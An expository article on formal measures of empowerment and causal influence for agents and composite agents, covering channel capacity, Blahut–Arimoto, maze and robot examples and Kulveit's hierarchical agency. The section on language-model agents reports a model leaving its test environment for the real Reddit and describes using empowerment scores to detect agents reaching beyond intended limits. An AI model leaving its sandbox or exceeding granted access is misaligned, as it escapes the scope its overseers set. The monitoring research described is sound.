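# Formal measures of empowerment for agents and composite agents

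## Agents, composite agents and the question of who can do what

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People and animals are agents, and firms and some computer programs can be treated as agents for many purposes. Agents differ in how much they can do, regardless of what they want. A prisoner may want the same things as a free person but can make far less happen. Empowerment measures this capacity as the most information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry into what the agent later senses or into the later state of the world. Other measures are based on how far an agent's choices cause events, or on how reliably it could reach a range of goals.

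Empowerment is harder to measure when agents contain other agents, as firms contain people and colonies contain ants. Joining a group can increase or decrease what each member can do, and the group may become able to do more while its members become able to do less. Finding out whether the group and its members can achieve their aims therefore requires measuring both.

### The loop between agent and world

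An agent senses and acts, and its actions change what it senses next. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*: when a person moves a hand, they immediately see the change. Kulveit contrasted this with large language models, which learn to predict text. During basic training, such a model does not affect the text it receives. Once people use the model, its outputs do change the world, but those changes influence its learning slowly or not at all.

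The standard terms for this loop can be illustrated by a woman in a cold flat with a radiator, a window and a thermometer. The *state* is everything about the flat at a given moment that affects what happens next: the temperature, the position of the radiator valve, whether the window is open, and how hot the boiler is running. She observes only part of the state, since the boiler is in the basement. Her *actions* are to open or close the valve, open or close the window, or do nothing. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does given what she has observed, for instance "below 18 degrees, open the valve". A policy may include chance, and it may depend on the past as well as the latest reading. After she acts, the flat moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and her action, and she gets a new reading from the thermometer.

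The *time horizon* is how far ahead one looks for the effects of an action. A minute after she turns the valve in the evening, the thermometer reads the same as before. After an hour it may have climbed six degrees. By the next morning the building's timer has reset the heating, and her choice no longer has any effect. Any statement about how much she can do must therefore specify a horizon, and a single action does not always have a larger effect over a longer one.

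### Bits, noise and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies a unit for the difference her choices make. It begins with *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone looks at its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values that X can take. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits, because it always lands heads.

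*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells us about another on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Two coins tossed separately have zero mutual information, while a fair coin and an accurate report of how it fell have 1 bit.

Suppose X is the position a person chooses for a light switch, on or off, and Y is whether the lamp is on or off. The wiring is bad, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the person chose. If the person chooses on and off equally often, the lamp is on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the choice, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is 0.47 bits, the same as for the bent coin. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is how much we learn about the lamp from knowing the choice.

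That figure depends on the person's habits as well as on the wiring. Someone who chooses "on" nine times in ten gets only about 0.21 bits through the same switch, and someone who never turns the lamp off gets none. To describe what the switch makes possible, one has to take the habits out, and *channel capacity* does so by taking the largest value over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

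For the faulty switch, the maximum occurs when a person chooses the two options equally often, so its capacity is 0.53 bits per press. Although each press fails one time in ten, a person could send close to 53 bits per hundred presses, with as few errors as desired, by spreading a message over many presses with a suitable code.

If the lamp does the opposite of what the switch indicates half the time, at random, the capacity is zero, because the lamp's state doesn't depend on the person's choice. If it does the opposite every time, the capacity is a full bit, because the person can get either result by pressing the switch the other way. Capacity measures how much the outcome depends on the choice, whether or not the outcome is the one the switch indicates, so it can include control that an agent can't use without knowing about it. With that caveat, the same calculation applies to the cold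 flat, with the valve and window in place of the switch and the thermometer reading an hour later in place of the lamp.

### Agents made of agents

A *sub-agent* is an agent that is part of a larger agent, and a *composite agent* is a system of sub-agents that one can usefully describe as an agent itself. Kulveit takes the test of usefulness from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by crediting it with beliefs, desires and some rationality. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is very short but predicts a good deal, while a physical account of the cat would be enormously long.

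Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post in the form of a conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude, applies the same test to groups. Claude worked through the cases, and Kulveit agreed. A corporation passes because people predict it well by ascribing to it goals, strategies and beliefs about its market. An ant colony also passes, as something that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen. A random crowd usually fails. The people in a shopping centre have no common decision to make and nothing that coordinates them, so an observer does better by thinking about individual shoppers and the physics of crowds. Kulveit conceded that he did not yet have a satisfactory answer to what makes a real composite agent.

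Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalised the test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* and applied it to simulated countries. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences about pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a simpler model, which treated each country as one agent with one set of preferences, still predicted the outcome. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others, the simpler model cut the prediction error by 95% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. Under median voting it cut the error by 89%. When a randomly drawn citizen dictated the result, the model did 9% worse than the assumption of no change. Some of that failure probably comes from the draw itself, which no model of a country could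 predict. Still, the populations were of the same kind throughout, and whether a country behaved like an agent depended on the rule that combined its citizens' preferences.

A change of prompt can turn a collection of AI agents into something more like a collective. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the group heard only "too high" or "too low". No agent saw the others' guesses or knew how many others there were. If all the agents react alike, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles. With plain instructions, the groups showed little of this division of roles. When Riedl gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents developed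 stable differences and their contributions began to complement one another.

Philosophers have long disputed the status of such collectives. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the paradigm of a collective that is itself an agent, with agency beyond the sum of its members' agency. Some critics argue that a group's moral responsibility is only the sum of its members' responsibility. A test based on prediction does not settle this dispute, but a collective's capacity can be measured anyway.

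### Why both levels need measuring

Kulveit's examples in the interview with Filan show that a group and its members do not always gain agency together. The members of a cult lose some of their agency to the group and begin to look like "slightly more robotic humans" who carry out a strategy that benefits it. A family that works well has some agency of its own, and belonging to it also makes its members more empowered. A group can also lose agency to its members, until it grows weak or disintegrates.

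The usual measures of preference satisfaction would find no problem in a cult, because its members, if asked, mostly approve of what they are doing and their preferences match the group's. A measure of what members could still do if they came to want something else might detect a problem. Kulveit said that in the good case agents at both layers are more empowered, and that how to measure this formally is an open question.

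Evidence from house-hunting ants suggests that a group's abilities are not just its members' abilities scaled up. A colony can choose the better of two nest sites even though no ant has compared them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (2014) describes a simple model that reproduces such choices, in which each ant either rejects a site and keeps searching or accepts it and recruits nestmates. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) reviews earlier findings that decoys and too many options mislead single ants but not colonies. In one hard perceptual task, colonies outperformed individuals, but individuals did better in an easy version. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues found in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020) that longhorn crazy ants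 carrying a load together use their numbers to extend their sensing range.

In trials with 7,150 groups of three to fifteen agents, Riedl found that each additional member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%. The game used in these trials penalizes uncoordinated members, and Riedl did not set out to compare teams with a single agent, so the figure can't be generalized to all teams.

### The case for a theory of agents within agents

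Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two people, two firms or two countries. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit claims that no comparable theory exists for the vertical relation between a whole and its parts, and that AI safety needs one. Before game theory, people understood cooperation and conflict in scattered, informal ways, through military strategy, board games and ethics, and probably few of them thought the subject was mathematical. Kulveit believes our understanding of agents within agents is at that stage now.

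On this account, a good theory would meet three requirements. Wholes and parts must be mathematical objects of the same type, so that one can apply the theory again one level up. The theory must be expressive enough to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. Its objects must also represent something like goals and beliefs. Existing theories each miss at least one of these requirements. Social choice theory, the study of how votes and preferences combine, works only from parts to whole, and typically produces a decision or a contract rather than another agent. It cannot easily express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing a world into agent and environment, suit actions better than goals. Markets and traders influence each other, but bids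 and prices cannot express most of what happens inside a group.

Kulveit gives two reasons for urgency, one about individual AI models and one about institutions that use AI. A model that has learned to be both helpful and harmless may contain parts that conflict, and nobody has specified how those conflicts should be resolved. Corporations and states could shift more and more of their thinking from people to machines and remain agents, while individual people lose the bargaining power that made these institutions treat them well.

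A later theory partly meets the first demand. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents every agent, part or whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The value an agent puts on an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's distribution, so the agent favours outcomes it thinks likely. The composite's distribution is the product of the members' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, with the result rescaled to sum to one. A member gains from joining if the average value it puts on outcomes is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

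Two friends choosing dinner can both gain by forming a composite agent. Each gives pizza a probability of 60%. The first gives curry 39.99% and sushi 0.01%, and the second reverses those two figures. With equal weights, the composite gives pizza about 98%, because multiplying the probabilities leaves little weight on any option that either friend considers very unlikely. Each friend's average value rises from −0.97 bits under their own distribution to −0.87 bits under the composite. Lee and colleagues proved that such unanimous gains are possible with three or more outcomes. With only two outcomes, two agents who disagree can never both gain. The members also cannot all gain if the composite averages their distributions, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide.

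This is progress on the requirement that parts and wholes share a type, but it concerns what members prefer and leaves open what they can bring about. A friend who gains in this sense might have no say in the next dinner. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) still lists the wider problem of composition as an open question. The difficulty is to say how an agent's powers, its spending limit, the restrictions it works under and its responsibility for the result should carry over when it hands a goal on to a second agent.

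Some readers of Kulveit's post doubted its premise. One asked whether Kulveit expected the first artificial general intelligences to be hierarchies of sub-agents, and if the key question was simply whether the agent at the top had the right aims. Kulveit answered that such a system would be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. The agent at the top is also not necessarily the strongest. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a composite agent with little power.

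The reader was not persuaded and replied that a single human mind is modelled very poorly as several agents. The idea that it can be modelled this way has been familiar since the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and is far more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. The reader added that AI systems will have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but that calling those components agents is not very useful. Filan was also unsure about treating the mind as a set of sub-agents. The same reader suspected that people in AI alignment rely too heavily on mathematics, since people have so far understood economies and minds by using a mixture of tools. Kulveit replied that a formal specification is likely to be more robust as systems grow more intelligent. An AI that trains itself to make what it reads "less surprising", using its own understanding of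 the word, may drift in a strange direction, whereas a mathematical definition of surprise would stay fixed.

About minds, the objection seems to me stronger than Kulveit's answer as the exchange stands, because his answer relies on the comparison with human minds that the reader rejects.

It does not apply to firms, colonies or teams of AI agents, whose parts are plainly agents or close to it. One can list the actions open to each part and ask what difference they make. Listing the actions of the whole is harder, because one must decide where the whole begins and ends.

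## Empowerment as channel capacity

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's possible actions to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as an alternative to utility functions that a designer has to write and adjust for each new case. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gave the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account, each of which gives the organism more options. Players of the board game Othello follow a similar rule of thumb, called mobility, when they prefer positions that leave them more moves.

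### The definition

The n-step empowerment of an agent is

Eₙ = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, Sₙ is its sensor reading after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the actions and the reading. The distribution p(a₁,…,aₙ) gives a probability to every whole sequence of actions, and the maximum is taken over all such distributions. The formula also depends on the channel, p(sₙ|a₁,…,aₙ), which is the probability of each reading given each sequence. The agent's body and surroundings determine the channel.

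Because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, it does not depend on the agent's actual policy, just as the person's habits did not matter in the faulty light switch example. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

The definition assumes that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and does not look at the sensor until the end. If the agent reacts to readings along the way, the appropriate quantity is directed information. The definition also requires the actions to cause the final reading, not merely correlate with it.

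### One number per agent or one per situation

The general form of empowerment averages over the states in which the agent might start. If r is the starting state and p(r) its probability, the general form uses the channel p(s|a) = Σ p(r) p(s|a,r). The state-dependent form keeps each state separate:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A;S|r)

Here A stands for the whole action sequence and S for the final reading.

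The two forms can differ greatly. Suppose half the rooms in a hotel have the light switch upside down. For a guest who doesn't know which kind of room they are in, either switch position turns the lamp on with probability one half, so the switch's general empowerment is zero. Within any particular room, the switch position completely determines whether the lamp is on, so the state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit.

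Partial knowledge gives a value in between. Suppose nine in ten switches on the first floor are the right way up, but only one in ten on the second floor. A guest who knows only the floor has 0.53 bits of empowerment, the same as with a lamp that ends up in the wrong state one time in ten. Klyubin and colleagues call such knowledge a *context* and showed that observing a context never lowers average empowerment. The examples below use the state-dependent form unless otherwise noted, because it distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

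### A robot on a grid

A robot on a large grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay still, and it senses its position. Each action determines the sensor reading, so the mutual information between action and reading equals the entropy of the reading. That entropy is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely. In a deterministic world, empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach.

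In the open, the five actions lead to five squares, and the robot's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Beside a wall it can reach four squares, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three distinct outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A robot walled in on all four sides still has five actions, but they all leave it in the same square, so its empowerment is zero.

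Over more steps, the number of reachable squares grows much more slowly than the number of sequences. In the open, the 3,125 possible five-step sequences end on only 61 different squares, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied the measure to mazes in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper to *Empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) reproduce the result for a ten-by-ten maze in their introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*. Five-step empowerment in that maze ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped places to 5.52 bits (46 squares) in the best connected ones.

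Now suppose the robot's wheels slip. It carries out the chosen action 80% of the time, and each of the other four 5% of the time. If it chooses all five equally often in the open, the entropy of its position is still 2.32 bits. But someone who knows the chosen action still has 1.12 bits of uncertainty about where the robot ended up. The difference is 1.2 bits, about half the robot's empowerment without slipping. Since 2 to the power 1.2 is about 2.3, the robot has the same empowerment as one with about 2.3 perfectly reliable moves. In the corner, the same slipping reduces empowerment from 1.58 to 0.79 bits.

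Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi whose moves go astray in a similar way. The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid and can pick up and drop off a passenger at four marked squares. Central squares generally scored higher than corners. The score also rose at the square where a passenger was waiting, and within two steps of it, because the taxi could pick up the passenger only there. With the passenger on board, the score rose around the destination. These are the places a taxi driver would want to go, although the calculation did not include a goal.

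### Why the maximum is needed

Calculating mutual information with every action equally likely is simpler than maximizing it over action distributions, but it can understate how much control the agent has. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. The agent can reliably choose between the two states, but if it picks actions uniformly, it reaches state 1 in 99% of cases, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, reached when the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the action that leads to state 2 and a total of 1/2 to the other 99.

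Such duplicates are normal over longer horizons, as in the earlier example where 3,125 sequences lead to only 61 squares. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent starts in a state where its two actions have different outcomes, in a world that also contains a trap. After one step, the uniform calculation and the maximum both give 1 bit. After five steps, the maximum is still 1 bit, but the uniform calculation gives only 0.19 bits because so many of the 32 sequences end in the trap.

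The figure from a uniform distribution also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the actions. Splitting "turn left" into ten slightly different turns with the same effect changes that figure but not the capacity. However, capacity is calculated from the distribution over actions that would send the most information, whether or not the agent would ever find or use it.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

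With noise, counting outcomes no longer works, and computing empowerment requires finding the best distribution over actions. The standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published in 1972. It takes the channel p(s|a) as input.

1. Start with a distribution p(a) over the action sequences, usually the uniform one. Every sequence needs some probability, because the later steps only multiply and can never revive a zero.
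2. Calculate how likely each reading is overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summing over the sequences.
3. For each sequence, calculate how much its outcomes differ from the overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/q(s)], summing over the readings.
4. Average these numbers, Σ p(a) d(a). This is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has changed by less than a chosen tolerance since the previous round.
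5. Otherwise multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and return to step 2.

Each round therefore shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive outcomes and away from those that do what many others do. In the example with 100 actions, each action starts at 1%, and the first estimate is 0.08 bits. State 2 has an overall probability of 1%, so the odd action has d = log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, while each of the others has about 0.01 bits. After multiplication, the odd action has a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the weights of the other 99 also add up to 1. Rescaling gives the odd action a probability of one half and splits the other half among the remaining 99. The next estimate is 1 bit, and further rounds don't change it.

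The algorithm takes longer to converge for the slipping robot in the corner. The uniform distribution puts 60% of the probability on the three actions that would keep the robot in place if it did not slip, and the first estimate of empowerment is 0.68 bits. The algorithm then shifts probability towards the two moves that lead out of the corner, which raises the estimate to 0.77 and then 0.79 bits. It converges with about a third of the probability on each of the three outcomes.

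The algorithm is exact in the limit, but the list of action sequences soon becomes too long. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and colleagues, called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their endpoints.

### Continuous worlds

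A joint angle or a temperature varies continuously. Without noise, any two actions with slightly different effects on such a quantity would count as fully distinguishable, and empowerment would always be at its maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulated machines, which can stand for the limited precision of real sensors. They replace the sum over readings in step 3 with an average over random samples. Where the agent does not know how its world works, they fit a statistical model to the transitions it has experienced. To look several steps ahead, they feed the model's average prediction back in as if it were certain. This understates the uncertainty and would tend to inflate the empowerment estimate, though they consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use.

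A much cheaper method applies when the effects of actions are roughly proportional to their strength. Suppose the final reading is S = Ga + noise, where a is a list of continuous actions, G is a matrix of gains, and the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. The strength of the actions needs a limit, for example a budget P for their average squared size, since otherwise the agent could drown out any noise and its capacity would be infinite. A standard operation on matrices, the singular value decomposition, finds combinations of actions that affect separate combinations of readings. The problem then splits into independent channels with gains gᵢ, and the capacity is

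C = Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the part of the budget that goes to channel i. The best division is pᵢ = w − 1/gᵢ² where that is positive, and zero elsewhere, with w set so that the parts add up to P. Engineers call this *water-filling*. One can picture a vessel with an uneven floor, whose height at each channel is 1/gᵢ². The budget is water poured into it, and w is the level it reaches.

Take a boat with a main engine of gain 2 and a side thruster of gain 1, so that the floor is 0.25 high at the engine and 1 at the thruster. With a budget of 0.75, the water just reaches a level of 1. The engine gets everything, and the boat's empowerment is 1 bit. With a budget of 2.75 the level is 2. The engine gets 1.75 and contributes 1.5 bits, the thruster gets 1 and contributes 0.5 bits, and the total is 2 bits. (With several agents, each one's actions can act as noise for the others, and the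 problem changes.)

For a nonlinear machine, one can compute G for small changes around its current state. This approximation is good as long as the allowed actions keep the machine in a range where its response is nearly linear, so it is poor for a robot that is about to hit a wall.

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) keeps the Gaussian noise but uses neural networks to model how its mean and spread depend on the state and the action. In a test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. This is the usual goal in pendulum control problems, but here nobody had to specify it.

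### Lower bounds from a decoder

A different approach avoids calculating the probabilities of outcomes altogether. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, begin from the other way of writing mutual information, as the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. They train a neural network, the *decoder*, to infer from the starting state s and the final state s′ which actions a the agent took. If q(a|s′,s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions actually taken, then

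I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + average of log₂ q(a|s′,s)

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Any error in them makes the right-hand side smaller, so it never exceeds the mutual information, provided the average is taken over enough cases.

The lamp that fails to match its switch one time in ten shows the effect. If a person chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the true mutual information between switch and lamp is 0.53 bits. A decoder that sees the lamp and assigns 90% probability to the switch matching it gives exactly that value. An overconfident decoder that assigns 99% gives 0.32 bits, and one that has learned nothing and always assigns 50% gives zero.

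Training alternates between two networks. The decoder learns from the agent's recent experience. Then the *source*, which proposes action sequences, shifts towards those that the decoder can recover from their outcomes. The source corresponds to p(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The method needs only samples from the world, so it works with camera images, where there are too many states to list. In small worlds, Mohamed and Rezende found that agents guided by these estimates behaved like agents guided by exact values.

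The drawback is that a low estimate can mean that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is bad at detecting it. Comparisons between agents are only fair if the decoder is about equally good at detecting each agent's influence.

### How the horizon and the sensors change the value

A longer horizon can raise or lower empowerment. In the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, one state has an empowerment of 0.77 bits over one step, 1.12 bits over two and 1.01 bits over five. In a maze, one-step empowerment depends only on the adjacent walls, so an agent in a tiny room may score the same as one in an open field. Over 100 steps, a maze of 100 squares has an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere if the agent can get from any square to any other in that time, so the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

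Between those extremes, empowerment calculated over a few steps can reveal something about the whole environment. In the maze, squares with high five-step empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all other squares. Salge and colleagues warn that nobody has worked out when this kind of relation holds in general. It fails, for instance, when an important object lies just beyond the horizon.

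The choice of sensor matters just as much. For example, in a grid with a box in the middle, empowerment is higher near the box if the robot can push the box and sense where it is, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. If the robot can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same everywhere, because moving the box doesn't change what the robot senses. If the box is too heavy to move, empowerment is lower near it, whether or not the robot can sense it, because the box blocks some of the robot's moves.

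Extra sensors can also inflate an agent's empowerment value. If an agent could sense its entire past, every action sequence would produce a different sensor reading, and its empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, no matter how little else the actions changed.

A figure such as "3 bits" means very little without details of how it was obtained. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) therefore ask researchers to state the horizon, the resolution or noise of the readings, and the estimation method, and to use the same noise model when comparing systems. They also ask researchers to label clearly any result where the output is the full state of the world, which a simulator can supply, rather than what the agent senses.

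### The control an agent has and the control it believes it has

An agent that calculates its own empowerment must rely on its own model of the world. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call empowerment *subjective* if the channel p(s|a) comes from the agent's beliefs, and *objective* if it comes from the world's true probabilities. An office worker who believes a dummy thermostat works has some subjective empowerment over the temperature but no objective empowerment. If the thermostat works but the worker believes it is a dummy, the reverse is true.

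Klyubin and colleagues had used the terms "objective" and "subjective" for a slightly different contrast in 2008. Their objective version starts from the true state of the world, and their subjective version starts from what the agent can infer from its own past readings. An agent may know the rules of its world perfectly and still not know which state it is in, as in the hotel with the upside-down switches.

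Wilson and colleagues illustrate the role of knowledge with a T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a sign that points to the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps getting the cheese or the shock. The agent has correct beliefs about these rules.

At the start, "left" and "right" look the same to the agent, since each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. Only going to the sign is different, so the agent has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. Once it has entered an arm, its empowerment is zero, even if it found the cheese. If it visits the sign first, it learns where each arm leads, so all three actions have different outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

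An observer who could see the cheese from the start would have calculated 1.58 bits for the agent's first move as well. Visiting the sign gave the agent the information it needed to use control that was already physically there. Whether the agent "had" that control before the visit is partly a question of definition, so anyone who reports an empowerment figure should say whose knowledge it assumes.

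Wilson and colleagues also separate *potential* from *actual* empowerment. Potential empowerment is the usual measure, which takes the maximum over all ways of acting. Actual empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they take from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal can send the ball almost anywhere, but one who wants to score will do only one thing, so the player's actual empowerment is low. In the T-maze, an agent that loves cheese always visits the sign first, so its actual empowerment is zero. Ideally one would measure what the agent can really do, given its errors and preferences, but Wilson and colleagues say they have no workable definition of that.

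### Estimates for language-model agents

A language model that browses websites or uses software tools acts and observes through text. It could see too many pages to list, and many different wordings describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating the *effective empowerment* of such agents. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an action and a later state under the agent's own policy, averaged over the states the agent visits. It does not maximize over action distributions, so it resembles actual empowerment and cannot exceed the capacity of the same channel.

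EELMA estimates empowerment from recorded runs. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then trains a network to distinguish what happened later in a run from passages drawn from other runs. The network does this once with the agent's current action as an input and once without it. The empowerment estimate, in bits, is the improvement due to the action, averaged over many steps.

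Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Both are small enough that effective empowerment can be calculated directly by counting. Across individual states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they had the game's descriptions reworded at random, counting failed because it treated each wording as a new state. Counting's typical error in the grid world was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

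Effective empowerment varied considerably with the agent's setup. Removing the instructions to reason step by step before acting lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent that could see its previous three steps had about 0.4 bits, while one that could see none had 0.3. Agents with higher effective empowerment in these games tended to earn higher average rewards across many goals.

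Results on realistic tasks were more mixed. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a set of websites modelled on real ones, where agents carry out tasks. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward rose together, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than the 0.16 reached by the best simple measure of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

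Some high scores had little to do with skill. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B scored about as high as two more successful models. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, where it reached many new pages but completed no tasks. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, all three models failed almost every task, and the smaller models scored higher. They invented invalid commands and received varied error messages, and the estimator counted that variety as influence.

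The Qwen result is a failure as a measure of skill, but closer to a success as a way to detect when an agent is reaching further than intended. Song and colleagues tested this second use by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and typing an invalid one −0.11 bits, although the estimator had been given no information that passwords mattered. The invented commands suggest that alarms based on such scores would sometimes be false.

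True mutual information is never negative, so the −0.11 shows that the estimates have errors about as large as some of the differences they are meant to detect. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far less capable than current ones. Dropping the maximum also brings back the footballer problem, in which an agent that always does the same sensible thing in a given state scores zero there. The game scores depend partly on the random goals the researchers assigned, which gave the agents reasons to act differently in the same position. Song and colleagues add that their measure misses indirect influence, such as when an agent gets its way by changing what other agents believe or decide.

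## Influence as cause: interventions and feedback

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it does not show which of two variables affects the other, or whether either does. For example, in a town where half the mornings are cloudy, rain might follow nine in ten cloudy mornings and one in ten clear ones. If a woman there takes an umbrella exactly when she sees clouds, her umbrella and the rain have 0.53 bits of mutual information, the same as the faulty light switch and its lamp. Clouds lead to both the umbrella and the rain, but the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

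An *intervention* distinguishes the two cases. It sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If the woman tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella, rain would be equally likely on days with and without the umbrella, and the mutual information would drop to zero. If someone tossed a coin to set the light switch, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits.

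### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turned this test into a measure. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea of a "do" operation, where p(b|do(a)) is the probability of b when someone sets A to a. The *information flow* from A to B is

F(A→B) = Σ p(a) p(b|do(a)) log₂ [p(b|do(a)) / q(b)]

The sum runs over all values of A and B, and q(b) = Σ p(a) p(b|do(a)) is the overall probability of b under the interventions. The formula is the ordinary one for mutual information, with p(b|do(a)) in place of p(b|a). The weights p(a) are the frequencies of A's values when nobody intervenes. In effect, an experimenter performs each action as often as the agent usually does, but independently of the circumstances that usually lead the agent to choose it.

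Ay and Polani compare the method to putting dye in a river. The river contains no dye of its own, so any dye downstream must have come from where someone poured it in. Random choices serve as the dye, because nothing else in the system is correlated with them. The comparison is limited because amounts of information flow, unlike amounts of water, do not add up.

Sometimes observation cannot replace intervention, however long it continues. Ay and Polani describe two systems that leave identical records. As an illustration, suppose two colleagues each alternate daily between red and blue shirts and never wear the same colour on the same day. Each may be copying what the other wore the day before, or each may be alternating independently. A friend could find out by tossing a coin to choose one colleague's shirt. If the colleagues copy each other, the other wears that colour the next day and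 the flow is 1 bit, whereas if they alternate independently, the flow is zero.

### Empowerment as the largest potential flow

Computing a flow requires choosing how often to inject each action. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguishes three choices. Ay and Polani keep the observed frequencies. Others have weighted all values equally, which gives a measure called effective information. Capdepuy uses the frequencies that maximize the flow, which gives the capacity of the channel p(s|do(a)), or empowerment.

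Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, accordingly call empowerment the "maximal potential causal flow" from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. The calculation treats the agent as free to take any action, whatever it has seen. This removes the agent's habits and the link between its actions and their usual causes, so the woman's empowerment over the rain is zero.

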